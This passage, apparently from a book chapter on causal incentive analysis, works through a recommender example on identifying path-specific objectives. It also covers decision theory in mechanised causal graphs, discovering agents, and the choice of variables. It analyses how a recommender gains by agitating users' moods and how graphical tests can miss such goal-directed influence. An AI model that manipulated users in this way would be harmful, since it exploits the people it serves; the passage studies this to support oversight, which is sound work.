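*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) presents a method for choosing experiments that would narrow the possible range of an unknown effect. The method can assign an infinite cost to an impossible experiment. In the paper's example, no trial can measure the share of people who would develop diabetes if and only if they exercised. An analyst can still assume that share is zero on medical grounds, which narrows the range for other quantities.

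### What the recommender's experiments leave open

The path-specific score of provocative posts is the rate at which users would click on them in the moods that neutral posts would have produced. We calculated it as 0.32 by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that a user's mood under neutral posts is independent of how that user would respond to provocative ones.

Without that assumption, we can only bound the score. If one thing is true of a share a of users and another is true of a share b, the share for whom both are true lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Neutral posts would agitate 0.2 of users, and 0.8 of users would click on provocative posts if agitated, so the share for whom both are true is between 0 and 0.2. Neutral posts would leave 0.8 of users calm, and 0.2 of users would click on provocative posts if calm, which gives the same range. Adding the two ranges gives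 a score between 0 and 0.4.

Both extremes are compatible with every experiment on posts, moods and clicks. The table divides users by how neutral posts would affect them, and gives their click rates on provocative posts:

| Link between mood and clicks | Users whom neutral posts would agitate (20%) | Users whom neutral posts would leave calm (80%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 if agitated, 0.2 if calm | 0.8 if agitated, 0.2 if calm | 0.32 |
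| Highest score | 1 if agitated, 0 if calm | 0.75 if agitated, 0.25 if calm | 0.40 |
| Lowest score | 0 if agitated, 1 if calm | 1 if agitated, 0 if calm | 0 |

The score uses the "agitated" rate for the first group and the "calm" rate for the second. In the second row, for example, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. Suppose that provocative posts agitate 70% of each group. Then, in every row, agitated users click on provocative posts at a rate of 0.8 and calm users at 0.2, whether the posts or an experimenter produced the mood. An experimenter who shows users provocative posts cannot tell which group each user belongs to, because that depends on how the user would have reacted to neutral posts.

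Neutral posts score 0.34, their ordinary click rate. An agent trained on the exact path-specific objective would therefore choose provocative posts in the second row and neutral posts in the other two. Experiments also can't determine whether the original recommender has subtractive intent, which depends on whether provocative posts score at most 0.34.

Experiments can, however, establish that the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood. Provocative posts earn 0.62 clicks per user and would earn at most 0.40 without their effect on mood. The recommender would therefore lose between 0.22 and 0.62 clicks per user without that effect, so the size of the incentive remains uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

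If we also assume that provocative posts never calm anyone whom neutral posts would agitate, the lowest possible score rises to 0.12, but the highest stays at 0.40, so we still don't know which posts score better.

Measuring more about each user can reduce the uncertainty further. If the site could identify irritable, excitable and placid users, and temperament fully determined how posts affected mood, an experimenter could show everyone provocative posts while keeping the excitable users calm. The resulting click rate would be the score we want. If temperament only partly determined this effect, some uncertainty would remain.

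### Is the independence assumption reasonable?

James Robins and Thomas Richardson criticise cross-world quantities because identifying them requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. They prefer models that assume independence only between outcomes under the same set of interventions. In the recommender, for instance, an experimenter can check whether users agitated by provocative posts click at the same rate as users the experimenter agitates directly. All three rows of the table pass this check. Pearl's models with independent noise also assume that a user's mood under neutral posts is unrelated to whether they would click on provocative ones. Only the first row satisfies this assumption.

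The stronger assumption is arguably plausible. If a trait such as impulsiveness linked a user's mood under neutral posts to their clicks on provocative ones, it would probably also link mood and clicks when the posts were the same, and experiments could detect that. The extreme rows avoid detection only because provocative posts are no more likely to agitate users whom even neutral posts would agitate than other users, which would be odd. But this is a reason to doubt only the extremes. A weaker link could still matter, because provocative posts need to score only 0.02 higher to match neutral ones.

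*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) presents models that separate what experiments can usually test from the cross-world assumption the analyst chooses. The analyst can therefore change the assumption without changing the testable part. For the recommender, one could report the score of 0.32 under independence alongside the scores under other assumptions.

### When one variable must take two values

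Even if we grant independent noise, experiments cannot identify every path-specific effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved when they can. The effect of X on Y along chosen paths is not identifiable from experiments if there is some variable R, other than X, such that:

- a chosen path leads from X to R;
- a chosen path leads on from R to Y; and
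- another path from R to Y is excluded.

Experiments are enough to identify a path-specific effect of X on Y if the noise terms are independent and there is no "recanting witness". A recanting witness is a variable R that has to respond to one value of X along one path to Y and to a different value along another.

In one example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches in AIDS patients. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics and headaches with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We want to include pneumonia's direct effect on survival but exclude its effect through antibiotics. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, and experiments cannot identify the effect of AZT that we want. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only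 through painkillers. We can exclude that path by setting headaches to the value they would have had without AZT.

The proof starts from two models much like the two sprinklers. Both give R the same distribution under each setting of X, but they differ in how often changing X would change R for the same individual. Independence between different variables' noise terms does not determine that frequency, because the two values being compared both belong to R.

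Earlier, we considered a user whose agitation increased both the length of a visit and the rate of clicking. Agitation is a recanting witness if we want only the effect that runs from posts to agitation to minutes to clicks, but not if we want the whole effect that passes through agitation. In the second case, experiments could identify the effect in a population with independent noise. In general, the identifiable effects are those we can isolate by cutting only arrows that leave X. Linear models are an exception, because we can calculate the effect along any path by multiplying its coefficients.

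This is a problem for agents that act repeatedly. Suppose today's posts affect how long users stay, and long visits affect both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's mood. Calculating a path-specific objective that protects mood requires the visit length under the actual posts for clicks, but under the default posts for mood. Visit length is then a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify their objectives beyond a single time step. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) also describes analogues of the natural indirect effect as very unlikely to be identifiable when treatments vary over time.

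### Splitting the posts into parts

Robins and Richardson's remedy, which they developed further with Ilya Shpitser, is to split treatments, as described earlier. This turns a question about mediation into a prediction about a future trial.

For the recommender, that trial would test the feed with provocative headlines and neutral text. Existing data cover only feeds where both are neutral or both are provocative. The click rate in the trial would be the path-specific score. The three rows of the earlier table give 0.32, 0.40 and 0 for that score, and the trial would show which, if any, is right.

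The trial assumes that the text affects users' moods but the headlines don't. If headlines also agitate people, the mixed feed will not reproduce the moods that go with neutral posts. The site can test this by comparing users' moods when the same text appears under each headline. It also needs evidence that the text affects clicks only through mood.

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) also challenge the common belief that experiments can never sample counterfactual distributions directly, and they study which ones a physical procedure can sample. Besides ordinary randomisation, they allow what *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls counterfactual randomisation, which amounts to physically carrying out an edge intervention. For instance, an experimenter might change the gender on a job application without changing the applicant's career.

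Splitting the posts does not remove a recanting witness. To separate agitation's effect on visit length from its effect on clicking speed, we would have to split agitation itself, perhaps into restlessness and impulsiveness. No such split would show whether the same patch of grass would be healthy both with and without water.

### Drawing moods at random

We could also change the definition so that each user gets a mood drawn at random from those that neutral posts produce in the population, rather than the mood that user would have had with neutral posts. If an experimenter can set moods, this is an ordinary experiment. The click rate for provocative posts would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 in every row of the table.

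Farquhar and colleagues' practical methods work similarly. They draw the protected variable from its predicted distribution under a baseline policy, given the current state. The training target then depends less on untestable links between worlds, but it no longer exactly matches the original definition.

Assigning moods at random can show an indirect effect through mood that no individual user experiences. Suppose that neutral posts leave everyone calm and provocative posts agitate half of users. The users who become agitated never click on neutral posts, whatever their mood. The other half would click on neutral posts only if agitated, but provocative posts leave them calm. If every user saw neutral posts in the mood that provocative posts would have given them, nobody would click. If we instead assigned the same mix of moods at random, half of the second group would be agitated, and a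 quarter of all users would click.

Carey concludes that measuring the strength of incentives from realistic data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. The random version is one such definition. It is better suited to a designer who cares about overall click rates than to one who wants to know how the agent affects particular people.

### Simulated users

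In a simulation, we can observe the same case under two choices. We run a simulated user with neutral posts and record their mood, then rerun the same user with provocative posts and the same random numbers, replacing their mood with the recorded one. Because we know the functions and the noise, we can also handle a recanting witness by storing its values under both choices and using each where the definition requires it.

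*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as a structural model in which the choice of words depends on random noise. The method infers noise that could have produced an existing text, then reuses it after an intervention on the model. This produces a version of the same text rather than an unrelated sample from the altered model.

This fully solves the problem only if the simulation is the system we care about, as in a game or a grid world. If the simulation stands in for real users, its programmer has chosen the links between worlds. Three simulators could implement the three rows of the earlier table, match the site's experiments equally well and still recommend different posts. More data of the same kind would not show which simulator was right.

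### What the graph can still rule out

These problems affect purely graphical conclusions less, because such conclusions don't require knowing the size of an effect. For example, we proved earlier that if there is no path from the posts to mood, there is no instrumental control incentive on mood. That proof works for each setting of the noise separately, so it holds however the noise terms are linked and needs no cross-world independence assumption.

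The same reasoning applies to path-specific training when the default is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the default may be inaccurate. A bad estimate may lead the agent to choose the wrong posts, as in the second row of the table, but the agent still gains nothing under the objective by changing a protected variable, provided the estimate doesn't depend on its action.

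The test for response incentives also assumes independent noise, because it uses d-separation to discard worthless observations, and d-separation relies on that assumption. But the independences it uses are between variables in the same world, so we can use data to refute them.

Designers still need to justify which arrows they draw, and an experiment can miss an effect. If provocative posts calm some users and agitate an equal number of others, the share of agitated users could be 20% under both kinds of post, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that posts have no effect on mood. Designers have better grounds for leaving out an arrow when they know how the system works, for example, that it records a user's mood before it chooses any posts.

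## Is an agent's decision an intervention?

An intervention on a variable stops it from depending on its usual causes, whereas an agent's decision depends on what the agent observes and wants. Yet decision theorists often calculate the value of an option as though choosing it were an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out that influence diagrams in effect treat every decision this way.

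The difference matters for the recommender that knows its users' temperaments. It shows neutral posts to placid users and provocative posts to everyone else. Under this policy, users who see provocative posts click at a rate of 0.8 and the others at 0.3, a gap of 0.5. But switching all users from neutral to provocative posts would raise the average click rate by only 0.28. The recommender's choices violate one of Woodward's four conditions, because temperament influences both the posts and, through mood, the clicks.

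The recommender itself can avoid this mistake by comparing posts separately for each temperament. Once we know a user's temperament, the choice of posts carries no further information about that user. The problem is harder when an agent's decision is correlated with something the agent cannot observe.

In Judea Pearl's account, an observer sees an agent's behaviour as having causes, and can predict it and treat it as evidence about the agent's motives. An agent who is still deliberating sees an action as an open option, which Pearl represents as do(X=x). Philip Dawid instead starts from interventions and uses influence diagrams to specify which variables someone can intervene on, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note in *Discovering Agents*. This treats an intervention as a kind of decision, but it doesn't follow that every decision is an intervention.

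### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theorists judge an option by the outcome they would expect if they learned they had chosen it. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice can't change what is in the box. If the million is there with probability q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

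Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this debate is misplaced. Both sides could use the same formula, the expected utility given the option, and disagree only about what the option is. The option could be the ordinary event of taking one box, which shares causes with the prediction, or an intervention that brings this event about. An intervention has no causes within the model, so it would normally carry no information about the prediction. Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, also interprets causal decision theory in terms of interventions and extends the approach to cases involving crystal balls or time travel.

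But someone facing a reliable predictor has no reason to think their choice is independent of the prediction. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how a defender of taking both boxes could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent would then accept that they are probably not making a genuine choice, but decide as though they were.

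### Objections to treating choices as interventions

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz (2017) objects that such interventions may not exist. The predictor might be fallible because it sees only some of the factors behind your choice. All the factors together could still determine the choice completely, leaving no independent cause to serve as an intervention. A robot whose program determines its decisions has no such independent cause, but it still has decisions to make.

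Even if your action has an independent cause, you may not control that cause. For example, random electrical fluctuations in your muscles might occasionally make you take one box. These fluctuations would count as interventions in the technical sense, but because you do not control them, their consequences are no guide to what you should choose.

Treating choices as interventions also doesn't always give the answer that causal decision theorists want. In a version of Schwarz's example, you are equally unsure between two hypotheses. On one, you have a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of staying healthy. On the other, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent on either hypothesis. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that you stay healthy then rises from 0.5 to

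0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

although you are certain that smoking does not improve your health.

Evidence about the effects of a decision causes similar trouble. In Stern's medical example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition can cause this, and the condition is more dangerous for the baby. Suppose 10% of babies have the condition, and a baby is underweight if and only if it has the condition or its mother smokes. If the woman doesn't smoke, the baby must have the condition, but if she does, the probability is only 10%. Smoking therefore looks attractive even if we treat it as an intervention, although it cannot change the baby's genes.

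Stern argues that restricting what counts as a genuine choice can solve these problems. On the strictest version, every option must have the same chance just before the agent decides. In the first smoking example, the chance of smoking would then be 0.5 on both hypotheses, so smoking would be evidence for neither, and the probability of staying healthy would remain 0.5. Stern leaves open whether real choices meet this condition.

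In 2017, Stern proposed calculating an option's value under each causal hypothesis and averaging the results, weighted by the probabilities the agent gave the hypotheses before choosing. Schwarz points out that interventions then become unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, we can treat "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty" as two hypotheses. Under each, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether we treat the choice as an intervention or as an ordinary event.

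We can use causal influence diagrams without settling whether a decision came about in the way an intervention would, because we compare policies by applying Pearl's operation to a model. The comparison assumes that replacing the policy leaves every other function unchanged, which is false if a predictor examines the policy.

### Intervening on a system that contains an agent

The agent may also respond to changes in its environment. Suppose someone keeps every user of the original recommender calm. If its policy is already set, it continues to show provocative posts and earns 0.2 clicks per user. If it knows about the change and can adapt, it switches to neutral posts and earns 0.3. The table compares this with two other interventions on mood:

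| Intervention on mood | Clicks if the policy stays the same | Clicks if the policy adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Every user is calm | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Moods are as neutral posts would leave them | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Every user is agitated | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The definition of the instrumental control incentive holds the policy fixed, so it uses the 0.32 in the second row. That is 0.30 less than the 0.62 the recommender earns now, as calculated earlier. If the designers stopped the recommender's posts from affecting moods and retrained it, it would lose slightly less, 0.28.

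The two figures can be much further apart. In the earlier example where the recommender could also show puzzles, which had a click rate of 0.61, its incentive was still 0.30. If it could adapt to losing its influence, it would show puzzles and lose only 0.01. The incentive measures how far the agent's current policy relies on its influence, even if another policy would do almost as well without it.

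Value of control, by contrast, is calculated with the agent free to choose a new policy. In the questionnaire example, accurate answers were worth 0.03 clicks per user because the recommender could start using them. If it had kept its old policy of showing everyone provocative posts, they would have been worth nothing.

### Mechanised causal graphs

An ordinary influence diagram doesn't show whether the policy adapts. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* therefore adds a node for the rule behind each variable. For a decision, this "mechanism" node is the agent's decision rule, and for any other variable it is the function or probabilities that determine the variable from its parents. In the resulting mechanised causal graph, each mechanism has an arrow to its variable, and each decision rule has arrows from the mechanisms that the agent takes into account when choosing it.

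In the recommender, the best policy depends on how posts affect mood and on how posts and mood affect clicks. Arrows therefore run from the mechanisms for mood and clicks to the decision rule for the posts. There are now two ways to make users calm:

- A *post-policy* intervention sets the mood variable after the recommender has chosen its policy. The policy doesn't change, so the click rate is 0.2.
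- A *pre-policy* intervention replaces the mechanism for mood with "always calm" before the recommender chooses its policy. The policy adapts, so the click rate is 0.3.

The terms "pre-policy" and "post-policy" refer to whether agents know about an intervention when they choose their policies, not to the order of events in the game. For a system that learns from repeated trials, a pre-policy intervention might change every trial, while a post-policy intervention might change one trial after learning has finished.

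The difference is especially important when there are several agents. In an example from the same paper, half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Workers decide whether to go to university, then a firm decides whom to hire. The firm can see who has a degree but not who works hard. A worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

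In one equilibrium, half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go to university. The firm hires all graduates and 80% of the others, and workers get 4 on average. Suppose a lottery sends a random half of all workers to university instead. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery and keeps its policy, graduates average 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and the others average 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the overall average is 3.75. If the firm does know, it ignores degrees and hires everyone, because hiring a random worker gains it 0.5 on average. Workers then average 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

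The game has other equilibria, such as one in which nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. A causal question about a game may therefore have several correct answers, one for each equilibrium.

Arrows between mechanisms violate modularity, because replacing one variable's function can change another's. Researchers who apply causal models to machine learning often assume that mechanisms are independent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule and the mechanisms that the best rule depends on.

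### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues use this failure of independence to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would do so. A thermostat or a trained policy that no longer learns is therefore usually an agent only together with the process that produced it.

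Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

so right is the better choice. If someone usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learned this, it would choose left. It would also choose left if the ice made it slip three quarters of the time.

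Experimenters can use such changes to draw an influence diagram without knowing in advance which variables are decisions or utilities:

1. *Find the arrows.* Hold everything fixed except two nodes, which may be variables or mechanisms. Change one and see whether the other responds.
2. *Separate ends from means.* Stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It does respond to changes in where the cheese is, even though getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so getting the cheese is a utility.
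3. *Check that the system responds because of its effects.* Stop the mouse's choice from affecting its position. It no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is, which confirms that the choice is a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change to a mechanism and break ties consistently. Experimenters must be able to set each variable to any deterministic function of its parents. Only decision rules may respond to other mechanisms for the sake of their effects. Finally, each agent's decisions and utilities must form a separate group, in which the decisions can affect the utilities.

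The last assumption excludes some important cases. If a robot and the person it helps have the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects only another agent's utility. Such an agent might still benefit from its policy, because the other agent may change its behaviour in response.

### A hidden route through a user model

Mechanised graphs also show a problem with the proposal, described earlier, to reward a recommender for the clicks a frozen user model predicts. The graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on mood, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on how designers obtain the model.

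Suppose the site trains a model to predict clicks from the posts alone, using records from the period when a coin flip chose the posts. The model will predict a click probability of 0.34 for neutral posts and 0.62 for provocative ones, so the recommender will choose provocative posts. If provocative posts had affected moods in the same way as neutral ones, the model would have predicted 0.34 for neutral posts and 0.32 for provocative ones, and the recommender would have chosen neutral posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts affect moods, even though no user's mood can alter the frozen model's predictions.

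In the mechanised graph, this dependence appears as a path from the mechanism for mood, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the system influences users in a goal-directed way. A path-specific objective with neutral posts as the default avoids the problem, because its scores do not depend on how provocative posts affect moods.

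Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical incentive tests are reliable only when no mechanism except a decision rule depends on another mechanism. The actor-critic system described earlier has a similar hidden route through the critic's policy.

### Decision theories in mechanised graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) returns to Newcomb's problem. In its graph, the agent's decision rule influences both the decision and the mechanism behind the prediction. Evidential decision theorists condition on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction, so they take one box. Causal decision theorists set the decision, which cuts its link to the rule, so they take both boxes. Functional decision theorists set the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction,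 so they take one box.

Two variants separate the theories further. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor adds the million if it predicts that you would take only that box after seeing the money. Once you can see the million, your choice provides no more evidence about it, so evidential and causal decision theorists both take the extra $1,000. But the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so they average only $11,000. Someone committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is visible would average $990,010. To get this result without an explicit commitment, an agent must choose a rule instead of a single decision, without conditioning on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues call such an agent "updateless".

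In the second variant, you play a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same source code. Each of you does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect. If we imagine changing only your copy, your twin's policy stays the same. Functional decision theorists instead imagine the shared code producing a different policy wherever it runs, which MacDermott and colleagues call a logical intervention.

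| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the decision and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Sets the decision, given observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Sets the decision logically, given observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
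| Updateless causal | Sets the rule physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Sets the rule logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The theories also differ in what an agent would have to know. A causal decision theorist could learn this from an experiment that assigns decisions at random, if the predictor can't foresee the assignments. An updateless causal decision theorist would need an experiment that assigns rules at random instead. A functional decision theorist would need to know the results of logical interventions, and nobody has yet worked out how to learn these, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest the updateless evidential theory as a practical substitute for the functional one. An agent using it needs to know only correlations, and the two theories seem to give different answers only in cases that philosophers regard as questionable.

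An agent's decision theory can also affect its incentives. In Newcomb's problem, no path of arrows leads from the decision to the prediction, so the usual test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. But a path leads from the decision rule through the prediction to the payoff, so an agent that chooses its rule can gain by influencing the prediction. Earlier incentive analysis assumed causal decision theory and did not look for such paths. Kenton and colleagues do not settle which agents learn to exploit them.

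## How much depends on the choice of variables?

An analyst can draw two accurate diagrams of one system and get opposite answers from the incentive tests. Carey shows this with an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The system is a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning system that stores an estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest estimate. In one diagram, the agent chooses an action to maximise reward. The action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so an instrumental control incentive on the next state is possible. In the other diagram, the agent is only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate, and its utility is that estimate. No path leads from the action through the next state to this utility, so the test rules out the incentive.

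We can turn the recommender into a Q-learner by letting it learn from clicks until it stores two numbers, 0.34 for neutral posts and 0.62 for provocative ones:

| | Utility is the click | Utility is the stored estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of provocative posts | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, with the moods that neutral posts produce | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Instrumental control incentive on mood | Yes | No |

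The second column is correct about the stored number, which doesn't change when the users are calmed. But that number, like the frozen user model's predictions described earlier, depends on how provocative posts affected users' moods while the recommender was learning. Carey warns that harmful influence may be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective" even where the diagram shows no incentive.

A finding of "no incentive" means that the utility in the diagram does not depend on the agent's influence over the variable. It helps predict the system's behaviour only if that utility accounts for how the system acquired its policy.

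### What the remedies achieve

Christiano had raised a similar objection in 2019 about a diagram of the actor-critic system described earlier, in which the critic is the only agent. Kenton and colleagues reply that their experiments for finding agents would reveal two agents here, so the single-agent test does not apply. This prevents the mistake, but they do not supply a replacement test, which would have to capture the influence that the actor and critic exert together. They also show that a coarser diagram, with only the action, the state and the reward, is accurate and restores the incentive to influence the state.

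The procedure still requires someone to list the variables first. Suppose an experimenter studies the recommender but leaves clicks off the list, then reverses the effect of posts on mood, so that neutral posts agitate 70% of users and provocative posts 20%. Neutral posts now earn 0.44 clicks per user and provocative posts 0.32, so the recommender switches to neutral posts. Because mood has no further effects in this model, the procedure labels it a utility, and agitating users appears to be one of the recommender's goals in itself. Similarly, if the experimenter leaves out a decision, the procedure mislabels that decision's effects as decisions. Carey adds that the results also depend on which variables the experimenter treats as mechanisms.

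### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this relativity is unavoidable. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and together these choices make up a reference frame.

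For a learning program that runs on a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal. Whether the program is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we choose, as Kenton and colleagues already noted. Goals are no easier to identify, since we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change.

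The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim than the argument requires. Some frames may predict a system's behaviour better than others, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose. The two diagrams of the Q-learner do not differ on which posts it will show. An analyst can avoid much of the dispute by saying which change to the system a claim about incentives concerns, and whether the system can learn again afterwards.

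Other recent papers disagree about how far agency depends on the observer. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a way of grouping states, a time horizon and a policy that keeps the agent in existence. It argues that this does not make agency an arbitrary observer effect, because these choices specify what is being studied, and it compares systems only under matching choices. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for agency in the system itself, in laws specific to the agent that hold at a coarse level of description. On that approach, facts about the system would have to determine which coarse description is the right one.

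Where a model's boundary is drawn matters for causation as well as agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pearl's remark that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside to intervene. Reutlinger disagrees, arguing that we can still set the universe's state in the equations and calculate what would follow.

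### When an intervention is ambiguous

Pearl's operation assumes that it doesn't matter how someone sets a variable. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how this can fail. In their invented example, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
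| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A diet that brings someone's total cholesterol to medium could leave them with a heart disease risk of 0.1 or 0.8. Observing people with medium cholesterol would not show which risk a diet would produce. With the example's figures for how common each kind is, about 61% of them have heart disease, which matches neither risk. A randomised trial would be misleading too, because it would measure only the effect of the diet the researchers happened to use and would not show that another diet might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range, assigning probabilities to the different ways of setting the total, or answering "can't tell".

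Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so the total has a definite effect on heart disease. The total still has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

"User opinion" and "mood" are probably more like the first version. Suppose that half of the users agitated by provocative posts become angry and half become anxious, and that angry users click on these posts at a rate of 1 and anxious users at 0.6. The average is the 0.8 in the original table. An experimenter who agitates people with insults would measure a click rate of 1, and one who uses alarming news would measure 0.6.

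The ambiguity also affects training. The path-specific score of provocative posts, with moods as neutral posts would leave them, was 0.32. If the fifth of users whom neutral posts agitate are all anxious, the score is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28.

If they are all angry, it is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

Neutral posts score 0.34 in both cases, so the agent's choice depends on a distinction that the variable "agitated" conceals.

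VanderWeele's *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (2018) proposes that setting X to x is well defined for an outcome if each person would then have a single value of that outcome, or a single distribution of values. If the outcome is clicks, setting someone to "agitated" does not meet this condition, but setting them to "angry" does, unless there are also different kinds of anger. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) adds that the intervention must be a suitable means of identifying the effect in question.

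### Variables that cannot vary separately

Nobody can change total cholesterol while holding both HDL and LDL fixed, because the total is their sum. Baumgartner argues in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that, because of a similar dependence, mental states cannot cause actions on Woodward's 2003 definitions. The argument is directed against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states have physical effects and depend on physical states but are not identical to them. Let M be a decision to raise an arm, P the brain process on which M depends, and A the movement of the arm.

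1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so P causes A by a route that does not include M.
2. M cannot change unless P changes.
3. An intervention on M with respect to A must be independent of every cause of A that is not on a path through M. P is such a cause.
4. No change in M is independent of P, so no intervention on M with respect to A is possible.
5. M causes A only if such an intervention is possible, so M does not cause A.

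Removing P from the model does not help, because the third step covers every cause of A, whether or not the model includes it. Weakening that requirement to cover only causes in the model would let bad experiments count as interventions. For example, if the model left out air pressure, an experimenter who set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure would count as intervening, and the needle would count as a cause of storms.

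One reply is to restrict the models to which the definitions apply. Woodward's condition of "independent fixability" requires that we could set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. A model containing both M and P fails this condition, which blocks the argument. But as Baumgartner points out, the definitions then don't determine whether M causes A in that model, and non-reductive physicalists want to say that it does.

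Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. On the amended definitions, as Baumgartner reconstructs them, an intervention on M may also change P and affect A through P, because M depends on P non-causally. The test for causation also no longer requires holding P fixed, so M causes A if this kind of intervention changes the arm's movement. Medical researchers already reason this way. They cannot give patients a drug while holding its chemistry fixed, but they do not conclude that taking the drug has no effect.

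Baumgartner accepts that the amended theory allows mental causation, but questions whether the theory supports it. The comparison with cholesterol is useful only if mental states relate to brain states much as a total relates to its parts, which would need an argument. The amendment also leaves the earlier ambiguity in place, since total cholesterol can still count as a cause of heart disease even though a medium total may either raise or lower the risk.

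In an influence diagram, the easier solution is to choose variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another, as Kenton and colleagues advise. A modeller could include "agitated", or both "angry" and "anxious", but not all three. Including all three would also make the tests for worthless observations give wrong results, because the tests use d-separation, which only accounts for dependences that arise from arrows.

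### Can we change one function at a time?

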